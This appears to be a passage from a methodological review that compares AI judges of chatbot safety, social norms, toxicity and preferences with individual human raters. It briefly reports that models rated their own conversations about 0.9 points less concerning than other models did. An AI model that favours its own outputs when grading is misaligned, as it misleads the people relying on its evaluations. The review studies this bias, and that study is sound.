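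The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the clinicians' deviations and that the additive model works for the rank correlations that Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated. They subtracted each clinician's average before comparing scores, so general harshness or leniency didn't count. (The intraclass correlation, which penalizes such differences, was only 0.31 between two clinicians.) They also chose replies evenly across the judge's ten score levels, which probably helped the judge by ensuring a wide spread in its scores.

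Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who had helped write the user profiles, also rated 270 whole conversations. These ratings agreed more closely with the automated scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73. Knowing the scoring scheme may have contributed to the closer agreement, and a whole conversation may be easier to score than one reply.

Clinicians can also disagree in ways that averaging doesn't resolve. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies on eight factors after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlations were only 0.09 to 0.30. Disagreement was among the highest for replies about suicide and lowest for replies about ADHD.

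The lowest figure was for whether a chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 on this factor because the chatbots rarely reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. A judge that gave those 163 replies a 3 would match the average of the two scores, and so come closer to it than either psychiatrist, but it would be applying a standard that neither holds.

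### Other safety judges

Some researchers compare a judge with the average of several human raters but compare the raters with one another, which favors the judge. Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) did this in *AnswerCarefully*, where GPT-4 judged answers to sensitive questions in Japanese. When GPT-4 had a reference answer, its ratings correlated at 0.667 with the average of three raters, while pairs of raters correlated at 0.666 to 0.698. The team called these correlations almost level and considered GPT-4 reliable enough to use as a judge.

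But with ρ at 0.68, the additive model predicts that another person would correlate at about 0.77 with the average of the three. GPT-4's correlation was well below that, at 0.667, which makes it equivalent to about half a rater. Without the reference answers, its correlation was 0.505, equivalent to about a fifth of a rater.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) is a validation study of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's alpha with their consensus was 0.81.

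When Bentley and colleagues instead counted GPT-4o as a fourth rater, the overall alpha was 0.76. GPT-4o also seems about as good as one clinician by the raw counts, since it disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 comparisons and pairs of clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350. Its apparent lead came from using the consensus as the reference. *VERA-MH* (2026) later cited agreement of at least 0.77 between experts and judges as a reason to trust the automated ratings, which is reasonable if the aim is to replace one clinician.

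Several other teams compare a judge and people on equal terms. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge of undesirable chatbot behavior agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time, slightly less often than the raters agreed with each other (88.9%). In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges scored 80 examples of models' reasoning and final answers, and their scores correlated with those of three people a little more closely than the three people's scores did with one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses leave-one-out properly, scoring the held-out person and the judge against the mean of the same two raters, though all three raters also helped write the paper.

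The next table makes the results of the studies that report correlations comparable. Where a study used an average as the reference, the table uses the additive model to estimate the judge's correlation with one person.

| Study | Judge with one person | Two people | Judge's worth in raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues, GPT-4 | 0.30 (estimated) | 0.26 (estimated) | 1.5 |
| Suzuki and colleagues, with reference answers | 0.59 (estimated) | 0.68 | 0.5 |
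| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| *Chain of Risk*, reasoning | 0.80 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| *Chain of Risk*, final answers | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.8 |

None of these judges is equivalent to much more than two human raters, and the highest figures are uncertain because, when raters agree closely, a small change in ρ changes the result a lot. If the raters of the reasoning in *Chain of Risk* had correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.74, the judge would have been equivalent to one rater, and 80 examples are too few to rule out a correlation of 0.80.

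With only two raters, the result can depend on which one the judge resembles. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a Gemini judge labeled 1,050 pairs of prompts and replies. The judge agreed with the first person on 95.4% of them, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.6%. The reported totals imply that the second person, who was stricter, disagreed with the other two on 54 pairs, while the first person and the judge each did so on 24. The judge's higher agreement may therefore only reflect a standard of harm similar to the first person's.

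### What a safety team can conclude

A team that would otherwise pay one crowdworker to rate each conversation could reasonably use a judge that performs like GPT-4 to sort conversations by how unsafe the crowd would find them. One round of GPT-4 ratings for all 350 conversations cost about $2 in 2024. If the team can afford three raters per conversation, the raters' average will be better. The team would need to repeat the comparison for a newer model. *PluriHarms* (2026) offers another large panel for this, with 100 people who each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts.

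A good correlation doesn't justify reporting the percentage of a chatbot's replies that are unsafe, because correlation doesn't measure how lenient a judge is. An early judge for VERA-MH was much more lenient than clinicians. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), it gave the best rating 88% of the time, while clinicians did so 46% of the time, and it never gave the worst rating, which clinicians gave 7% of the time. Yet it matched the clinicians' ratings 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the aspect of safety, while clinicians matched one another 36% to 48% of the time. If the paper counted both kinds of match the same way, a judge that was close to a constant predictor agreed with clinicians more often than they agreed with one another.

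The team also needs to know how many of the worst replies a judge misses. Of the four judges in the study by Bentley and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians' consensus, at 0.82, but it also missed the most ratings that the consensus marked as having high potential for harm, catching only 77% of them. GPT-5.2 caught 85%, though its overall agreement was lower, at 0.78.

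However, a judge can catch most harmful replies by flagging too many replies overall. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the counseling replies that experts considered harmful, but its kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. A judge that called every reply harmful would catch all the harmful ones and have a kappa of 0.

Comparing chatbots is safest when a judge makes the same errors about all of them, because those errors cancel out. Weilnhammer and colleagues found an uneven bias when they had four models score conversations that included their own. On average, a model rated its own replies 0.9 points less concerning on the ten-point scale than the other three did, so the team excluded self-ratings from its main results. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for its own conversations but 0.71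 for Gemini 3's. Favoritism may not be the main reason for this gap, because the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations.

Bentley and colleagues suggest pooling several judges to reduce the bias of any one judge. Pooling can only cancel errors that the judges don't share. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models rated the harmfulness of stereotypes and disagreed with one another noticeably less than people did, so an extra model may add less than an extra person.

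People should rate the sample used to check a judge before they see the judge's scores. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one rater labeled 2,123 conversations with AI companions, then revised the labels while consulting models' predictions. A judge's agreement with the final labels therefore partly reflects the models' influence on that rater. The sample also needs plenty of replies the judge rated safe, because any harms it missed will be among them.

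## Judgments of everyday social norms

The critics' argument is harder to make about everyday norms than about safety. People who rate how appropriate it is to sing on a bus may already be guessing what others think, in which case a rating far from the average looks more like a mistake than a minority opinion. Strimling and colleagues use this argument to defend their finding that models beat nearly everyone at judging everyday norms.

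The researchers combined 37 behaviors, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario's averaged label is its mean rating, and the measure is mean absolute error from that label. The researchers tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three other models that August.

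| Model | People beaten, decimal answers | People beaten, whole numbers | Average error, decimal answers | Average error, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4.5's result for decimal answers (100%) next to the other models' results for whole-number answers. When all four models are compared on whole-number answers, GPT-4.5 beat 553 of the 555 people, and its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was under one percentage point.

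### The error of an honest rater

The participants' typical error follows roughly from how much they disagreed. The median standard error of the scenario averages was 0.32. A standard error is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number, and the paper gives about 40 ratings per scenario, so the standard deviation was about 0.32 × √40 = 2.0 points. (If 555 people each rated 50 of 555 scenarios, there should be 50 ratings per scenario, which would make it 2.3.)

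If ratings follow a bell curve, their average distance from the mean is 0.8 standard deviations. A participant who honestly reports personal views, and whose views differ from the average by a typical amount, will therefore miss the averages by about 1.6 points. A model beats the typical participant if its average error is smaller than that, and GPT-4.5's was less than half as large.

Luck would not bring such a rater's average error close to GPT-4.5's. Over 50 scenarios, chance would move it by about 0.17 points either way, so the luckiest of 555 equally typical people would still have an average error of about 1.1. A few participants did much better than that, so some people's ratings really are closer to the average than others'.

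However, a panel of ordinary raters would do as well as the models. The average rating of six typical people would miss by about 0.7 points and beat almost every participant, even though none of the six has special knowledge of manners.

A language model may resemble such a panel because it learned from text written by many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) adopts this view in its working assumption that a model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training data.

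Haggstrom considers the game rigged in favor of humans, since what people typically say determines the right answers. That is true of people as a group, because no model can be more accurate than the average it has to match. But the game is closer to being rigged against an individual, because averaging reduces the noise in the label but not in one person's answers.

### What else differed between people and models

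Strimling and colleagues tested two of the differences between the participants' situation and the models'. The first was that the models could answer in decimals, while participants had to choose whole numbers. Because of this restriction, even a participant who knew every average exactly would miss by about a quarter of a point. Rounding the models' estimates removed their advantage and raised their errors by only 0.07 to 0.09 points.

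The second was that each person rated 50 scenarios while the models rated all 555, so some people may have had harder ones. When the team compared each person with each model on the 50 that person had rated, the results were almost the same.

They didn't test the effect of using the mean of five answers from each model. The effect was probably small, because their follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, found that a model makes similar errors each time it runs.

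They also compared models with individuals only on absolute error, which penalizes people who are a little strict about everything or who favor the ends of the scale. The models' ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5's estimates explained 91% of the variance in the averages and GPT-4.5's explained 89%, yet GPT-4.5 had the smaller average error.

GPT-4.5 would probably beat the typical participant on correlation too. Under the additive model, a typical rater explains a share of the variance equal to the inter-rater correlation, ρ, so matching GPT-4.5 would require a ρ of 0.89. With a deviation variance of about 4, the variance of the scenarios' shared values would have to be about 32, but the largest variance possible on a scale from 0 to 9 is about 20. A typical participant could match GPT-4.5 only if more than a third of the deviation variance came from general strictness or leniency, which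 does not affect correlation.

Self-inclusion apparently helped the people, but only very slightly with about 40 raters per scenario.

The largest difference was that the models estimated an average while the participants gave their own ratings. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests giving people the models' task in future research.

### Ratings as reports on a shared norm

Strimling and colleagues argue that the two questions are close enough to compare. In their view, a rater who calls a behavior inappropriate is reporting a standard they believe others share, more than expressing their own taste. Someone may love singing on buses and still know that the other passengers mind. On this view, each rating is an estimate of the norm, and a person far from the average has misjudged it, much as someone can be wrong about what a word means in their own language.

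The wording of the scale supports them. It runs from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate "in this situation", and doesn't mention whether the rater would mind. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey study from the same research group, likewise describes social situations as having unwritten rules about what people consider appropriate. If such rules exist, knowing them is a skill, and one person can be better at it than another.

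The defense is plausible for many scenarios but weaker where people disagree most. The largest standard error was 0.53, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.4 points if that scenario had the usual 40 ratings. Ratings spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of 2.9, so people probably clustered toward the two ends. The average then falls between the two groups and may describe a norm that hardly anyone recognizes.

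The average can also differ from the norm when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose nine people in ten rate a behavior 9, meaning entirely acceptable, and the tenth rates it 0. The average is 8.1, so the nine who correctly report the norm each miss by 0.9 points, while a model that answers 8.1 has no error. The model has correctly predicted that a few people will give odd answers, which is useful for forecasting a survey but isn't knowledge of the norm.

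Strimling and colleagues cite work on pluralistic ignorance, in which people misread what others privately think, as evidence that people try to infer others' attitudes. These misreadings can also bias the average rating. If most passengers don't mind phone calls on a bus but each believes that the others do, the average rating will be too strict, and a model that matches it will make the same mistake about what passengers would tolerate.

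The paper's title says that models exceed "individual human accuracy in predicting everyday social norms". This claims more than the comparison shows, because nobody asked the participants to predict anything. The data do show that GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Haggstrom adds that, for both models and people, knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it, and that the study measures only knowledge.

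### Reading in church

GPT-4.5's largest errors are hard to reconcile with the idea that it understands norms better than everyone. It rated reading in church 2.7, while people's average rating was 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants had hymns, prayers and scripture in mind, while the model rated the scenario as if it described someone absorbed in a book. If people disagreed about this scenario as much as they did about a typical one, more than nine in ten were closer to the average than GPT-4.5 was.

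Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in church even lower, at 2.4. It rated reading in class 2.2, while people's average rating was 7.9. All four models rated mumbling at the movies too low, perhaps because the word sounds negative even though talking quietly is considerate in a cinema. They all rated kissing there too high.

But such failures are rare. GPT-4.5's ten largest errors ranged from 2.4 to 4.7 points and made up only 8% of its total error over the 555 scenarios. A typical participant would miss by 2.4 points or more on about 11 of 50 scenarios. If the defense is right and the participants' deviations are mistakes, people make large mistakes much more often than GPT-4.5. If the deviations are honest minority views, it is unfair to count them against people, and GPT-4.5's odd rating of reading in church is the more serious failure.

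The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Perhaps a fifth of this correlation comes from noise in the human averages, since an average that happens to be too low makes every model look too lenient. The rest probably comes from a bias the models share.

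Correlated errors limit how much a panel of models can improve on one model. The four models' errors have an average correlation of 0.49, so if the errors are similar in size, averaging all four models would shrink the typical error by about a fifth. Averaging four people whose errors are unrelated would halve theirs.

### Asking people to estimate the average

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to give their own ratings or to estimate the average rating, then score both groups and the models against averages from separate raters. People and models would each give one whole-number answer per scenario. If the people estimating averages did about as well as the models, the original result would mostly reflect the difference between the two questions. If they remained far behind, the models would be better than individuals at estimating what a population thinks.

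The follow-up study, published in *Communications AI & Computing* in 2026, ran the central part of this experiment by asking 320 people to estimate the averages from the earlier survey. The six models clearly beat the average person, which is good evidence for the narrower claim because both the people and the models were estimating those averages.

Noise still accounts for much of the gap. Individuals' estimates had large errors that differed from person to person, so averaging the estimates greatly improved accuracy. Averaging several models' estimates helped little, but combining people and models did substantially better than using either alone. The best use of a model here may therefore be to combine its estimates with people's.

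The follow-up also found that people often gave extreme answers, treating behavior as simply right or wrong, even when they were estimating an average. This habit leads to large absolute errors. Suppose the averages are spread evenly from 0 to 9 and someone puts every scenario on the correct side of the middle, but answers only 0 or 9. Their average error is 2.25 points, the same as if they had always answered 4.5. Yet their answers correlate at 0.87 with the averages, so they know a good deal about which behavior people accept.

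### Ninety societies

Later models did less well against individuals in a much larger survey. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used 150 scenarios that 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated from −2.5 to 2.5. They asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario, and again averaged five answers. They scored each person against the other respondents in the same society.

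| Model | People beaten, average over societies | Average error | Average tilt (negative = too strict) | Correlation within a society | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 0.68 | −0.19 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 0.85 | −0.44 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 0.87 | −0.32 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 0.93 | −0.64 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

Results varied widely between societies, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 beat 2% of respondents in one society and 92% in another, and even Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 17% to 99%.

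GPT-5's average error was 9% of the length of the scale in the American study and 17% in the larger survey, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the scenarios and scales were different. In the larger survey, all four models were too strict on average and exaggerated the differences between scenarios. Their estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much within a society as the survey averages did, so they weren't reducing their error by staying near the middle. Noise averaging gives a model a large advantage over individuals, but enough bias can cancel it.

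The share of people a model beat depended more on how well it used the scale than on how well it ordered the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 beat far more people than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini's estimates correlated better with the survey averages within societies. Eriksson and colleagues warn against using these percentages to rank the models, because only some of the models reasoned before answering.

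The last column of the table measures knowledge that is not easily mimicked by averaging out noise. For each scenario, it shows the correlation between how strict the model expected each society to be and how strict each society was. The correlations were low, and the models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. GPT-5 did fairly well on kissing, with an average correlation of 0.62, but hardly better than chance on talking, with 0.07. Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the most people, had the lowest overall correlation of the four models.

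The survey used convenience samples, about 70% students on average, so the low correlations might partly reflect who answered. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues told GPT-5 to estimate university students' ratings and compared its estimates with the students' average ratings. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

They also asked the models directly how appropriate a behavior was in a society, without mentioning survey respondents. On a sample of 30 scenarios, this raised the correlation across societies for three of the models (from 0.21 to 0.31 for GPT-5.4, the largest change) and left Gemini's almost unchanged. The models could therefore tell societies apart about as well or better without being asked for an average. The published comparison doesn't include absolute error, so it doesn't show how much asking for an average helps a model beat individual people.

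## Toxicity ratings where people also guess the group's average

Research on toxic comments, in which people and models estimated the same average, offers the strongest case for taking a model's win seriously. Amin and colleagues hold that the fair question is then whose estimates have less error, so a model deserves credit for having little noise.

### The comments and the guessers

Duan, Li and colleagues collected most of the human data in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (2025). They chose 120 social-media comments, half aimed at women and half at men, with equal numbers from the bottom, middle and top thirds of a machine-predicted toxicity score. At least 50 women and 50 men rated each comment on a five-level scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". The averaged label for each gender is the percentage of raters of that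 gender who chose one of the two toxic levels.

Another 258 people did perspective-taking. They read the same definitions and guessed what percentage of women or men would call each comment toxic. They had not taken part in the first round and never saw its results.

Amin and colleagues then recruited 97 non-binary people, some to rate the comments and some to guess how non-binary people would rate them. Each comment received only about 15 direct ratings and 3.5 guesses, compared with about 54 and 8 for women and men. If 63% of non-binary people find a comment toxic, which is about the average for these comments, the share in a sample of 15 would typically be off by 12 percentage points through chance alone.

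The models received the guessers' question and definitions and answered with a percentage. They saw no ratings and, in the main experiments, no examples.

### What averaging can remove

Amin and colleagues split the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between two estimators' errors apart from the bias. Only the last part shrinks as the panel grows. The middle part, the correlation floor, would arise if, for example, all the guessers came from the same online forum and shared its slant.

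In a hypothetical example, 90% of women find a comment toxic. People's guesses average 65%, with a standard deviation of 25 points and a γ of 0.2. A model's guesses average 75%, with a standard deviation of 3 points and no correlation between repeated answers. The table gives the expected squared error in squared percentage points.

| Number averaged | Direct ratings | Guesses | Model estimates |
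|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,250 | 234 |
| 3 | 300 | 917 | 228 |
| 10 | 90 | 800 | 226 |
| 50 | 18 | 760 | 225 |

The model is off by 15 points every time, and repeating the question hardly helps. It is still more accurate than the average of three direct ratings, because each rating counts as either 0% or 100%. The average of ten direct ratings is much more accurate than the model. People's guesses of the group's average never become as accurate as the model or the direct ratings, however many are averaged, because most of their error is bias.

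The expected squared error of a single direct rating is again the spread of opinion in the group. For a yes-or-no judgment, that spread is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that finds the comment toxic, so one model estimate beats one direct rating whenever

bias² + V < p(1 − p)

How hard this condition is to meet depends on how divided the group is. The next table shows how many percentage points off a model can be and still tie with direct ratings.

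| Share who find the comment toxic | Against one direct rating | Against the average of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 22 |
| 80% | 40 | 18 |
| 95% | 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 |

When a group is evenly split, a person's direct rating is always 50 points off the group's average, so no guess from 0% to 100% can do worse. The model has to be accurate to do as well as a typical rater when 99% of the group agrees.

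### How the models did

Amin and colleagues compared three GPT models with individual human guessers. The models had lower squared error for all three groups, with lower bias and much lower variance. Guessers tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic, while some models overestimated it. For women's opinions, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings. This comparison slightly favored the direct ratings because they came from the same pool that set the averaged label, a mild form of self-inclusion.

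People misjudge one another's opinions on other subjects too. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that people widely underestimate how many others support climate action. Language models predicted these misperceptions in 125 countries to within about 5 percentage points. Adding more guessers would not fix this error, because most of them would make it too.

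The win over people guessing the group's average is solid, but their guesses are a weak baseline. Duan and colleagues found that averaging guesses gave a larger squared error than averaging the same number of direct ratings at every panel size, even for a panel of one, where a direct rating can only be 0% or 100%.

This bar may be low. If the true percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50% for every comment would be as accurate as averaging two direct ratings, and would therefore beat a typical guesser. Under the same assumption, a model worth three to five direct ratings would typically miss by 18 to 24 points, compared with 29 for the constant answer. The model would have learned something about the individual comments, but less than "three to five raters" suggests. The constant answer would do worse if raters were nearly unanimous, one way or the other, on most comments.

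The reported split between bias and variance can also mislead, because the bias is a signed average over all the comments, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. A predictor that always gave the overall average would have zero bias and zero variance on this measure but could still be badly wrong about most comments. The cancelling probably affects the human results, since Duan and colleagues noticed that guessers underestimate the toxicity of toxic comments and overestimate that of healthy ones. Squared errors don't cancel, so the models' lower total error stands.

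The evidence for a correlation floor has a similar problem. Panels' guesses improved quickly as the panels grew and then levelled off, which Amin and colleagues consider consistent with such a floor. But they formed the panels by drawing guesses independently from one pool. Averaging independent draws eventually removes all the variance, so the remaining error must have been bias on individual comments. The formula is right, but this experiment can't show how large γ is for real panels.

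Comparing two versions of one model gives the clearest evidence that low noise matters. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, had an average bias of about 1 point before the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and about 10 points after it. Its variance fell from 330 to 10 squared points. The assistant version was more biased but had lower squared error for a single estimate. Averaging many answers from the raw version would reduce its variance and could reverse the ranking.

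Amin and colleagues also have an explanation for people's larger bias. Someone guessing a group's opinion can be wrong about who belongs to the group and about how those people would react. They expect these two mistakes to push a person's guess in the same direction, because both come from the person's own social circle. If each mistake lowers the guess by 10 points, the total bias is 20 points and its square is 400, twice the sum of the separate squares. They think a model's two mistakes may partly cancel because they come from different stages of training.

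Women made much larger errors than men when guessing men's opinions, which fits this account. The difference was smaller when men guessed women's opinions. However, the study didn't measure the two kinds of mistake separately, so people may simply know less about groups they don't belong to.

Better questions can also help people. Guessers were less biased when Duan and colleagues asked them to estimate the percentages for women and men together. When ratings from the target group were expensive and the budget was small, the best method was to collect many cheap guesses from outsiders and correct them with one to three direct ratings. A few direct ratings might also correct a model's bias.

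### Rare groups, reasoning and group differences

Amin and colleagues found that the models' advantage has limits. Using the DICES safety ratings, they asked 16 models to estimate the average ratings of college-educated people, then college-educated women, then college-educated Black or Latino women. Every model's error rose as the group became narrower. Averages for smaller groups are noisier, which would raise anyone's error, but GPT-5.1's bias also grew, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

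The number of labels that describe a group is a poor guide to how accurately a model predicts the group's ratings. Several models had lower error for Gen Z men with no more than a high school education than for Gen Z people in general, perhaps because the models' training text represents these men well.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group can make it less accurate about that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate texts with and without such an instruction, then compared the answers with the group's full spread of ratings. On offensiveness, telling instruction-trained models to answer as a Black person lowered their similarity to Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.087 for Black women.

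The models seem to have applied a stereotype. Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, but the instruction moved the models' ratings about 50% too far. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model to answer as a woman also raised its ratings. This is compatible with the results for women in the toxicity study, because the models there estimated a percentage instead of answering as a member of the group.

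Reasoning before answering often made the estimates worse. In the traces that Amin and colleagues inspected, models shifted from predicting what people would say to deciding whether a comment met the definition of toxicity. For a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did.

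This kind of reasoning tended to lower the estimates. That helped Qwen3 8B, whose estimates averaged 79% when the true average was 63%, but hurt Qwen3 32B, whose average of 61% was already slightly too low.

How a model is trained may matter more than whether it reasons. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how raters would divide over hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. Models trained to reason toward a single correct answer beat ordinary models built on the same base in only 18% of comparisons on contested items, but in 62% on a random sample. Ordinary models usually improved when told to think step by step, including on contested items.

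Estimates can also score well overall without capturing how groups differ. To test for this, Amin and colleagues subtracted one group's percentage from another's for each comment and correlated the estimated differences with the true ones. A model that gives the same answer for both groups provides no information about how they differ.

When the groups were women and men, people guessing their own group's opinions had a correlation of 0.27, people guessing the opposite sex's opinions had 0.35, and the best model, GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning, had 0.34. None of the differences between people and models was statistically significant.

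People did better than the models on the differences between men and non-binary people. Guessers from those groups scored 0.31. Several models scored below 0.08, and only GPT-5.1 at low or moderate reasoning effort came close to the guessers. Amin and colleagues treat this as a real human advantage.

The evidence for that is thin. The reported p-values of 0.02 to 0.03 appear to come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.04 to 0.06. With 19 models to compare, a few such results are likely by chance. The human figure also probably averages several people's guesses per comment, so noise averaging may have favored the people this time.

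Neither people nor models could predict how women's ratings differed from non-binary people's. Amin and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely agree, because the true differences had a spread of only 0.032. If 0.032 is a standard deviation, it equals about 3 percentage points, which is less than chance alone should produce with 15 non-binary raters. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is about 18 points, which isn't small.

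### Opinion and harm

When people and models both guess the group's average, people don't lose points for holding unusual opinions. A person who guesses that 30% of women would object to a comment, when 80% do, is wrong about women's opinions, whatever that person thinks of the comment. A model that makes smaller mistakes of this kind is better at the task.

But the task is still to predict opinion, and predicting opinion well is different from judging harm well. Suppose a comment contains a coded insult that only 20% of a group recognizes. The correct estimate is 20%, though a moderator who knows the code might reasonably treat the comment as seriously as an open insult. A model that recognized the code and answered 90% would score badly.

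The definitions in the toxicity study describe a toxic comment as one likely to make somebody leave a discussion or give up on sharing a view. Researchers could therefore test predictions of behavior as well as opinion, by recording how often readers leave after seeing a comment and checking whether the models or the people predicted this better.

Critics raised the same issue about earlier classifiers. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) argues that the makers of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, should either state clearly that it detects toxicity according to majority opinion or change it to better account for minority ratings. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommends five ratings per comment as a good balance of cost and accuracy, but warns that no combined label will suit every demographic group. One model estimate may be worth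 nearly five ratings, but the same warning applies to it.

Amin and colleagues accept that accuracy isn't always enough. When a decision affects a community, its members may have a right to take part, even if a model could predict their average answer.

### Minority views

Another objection is that an average hides minority views. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the men all chose the middle level or the one below it, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. The same average can therefore describe two very different sets of opinions, though eight people are too few to show how men and women differ in general.

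For yes-or-no questions, the percentage who say yes determines the whole distribution, as the formal setup in Ni and colleagues shows, so a model that answers 30% has reported the minority. That minority disappears only when somebody turns the 30% into the label "not toxic". The objection therefore applies more to majority votes than to averages.

The reply doesn't show how strongly people feel or who they are. The toxicity study counts "toxic" and "very toxic" as the same answer, so the result is the same whether 30% of people are mildly annoyed or deeply hurt. Asking about each group separately would help identify the minority, but the models are less reliable about small groups and differences between groups.

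Amin and colleagues also reply that estimating the average is a first step, since a model that gets the average wrong is unlikely to get the rest of the distribution right. This is reasonable, but a model that gets the average right may still get the rest wrong. In the Reddit example, a model could predict the average of 0.375 perfectly and fail to predict that the women disagreed much more than the men.

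Other researchers try to capture the disagreement itself. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing All Sides*, treat disagreement about hate speech and sexism as a range of perspectives that models should account for. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, also reject the assumption of a single truth. When they correct models' labels, they aim to estimate the distribution of ratings across groups.

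A model's errors may move its labels toward a minority's view as well as away from it. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) compared six models with individual raters of emotions and moral views. In 7 of 12 comparisons, raters who were further from the averaged label agreed more with the models. The pattern was weak, reaching statistical significance in only two comparisons.

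Because a model's ratings have low variance, they will repeatedly lean toward the same views. A platform that uses one model for every comment could make the same mistake about the same group thousands of times, whereas a changing panel of raters would sometimes include people who object. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend regular checks by people, with separate results for each group.

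## Preferences between two model answers

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to rate each one, so developers compare chatbots by showing someone a question with two answers and asking for a choice. A language model that makes such choices is called a preference judge, and developers use it to rank chatbots. A reward model is used similarly during training, but it scores each answer, and the answer with the higher score is treated as the better one. To validate either model, researchers measure how often it agrees with people and compare that with how often people agree with one another.

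### A 70–30 split

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and a judge always picks A. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time, because both pick A 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both pick B 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose the reference is the majority vote of three other people. At least two of the three pick A 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the judge scores 78%. A person matches the majority by picking A when the majority does (0.7 × 0.784) or B when the majority does (0.3 × 0.216), so a person scores 61%.

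| Reference | Judge that always picks A | One person | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Majority of three others | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Mismatched: majority for the judge, one person for the person | 78% | 58% | 20 points |

The judge wins because it always picks the more popular answer. It could pick the less popular one fairly often and still win, but a judge that picked the popular answer on only 70% of such pairs would tie with a person against either reference.

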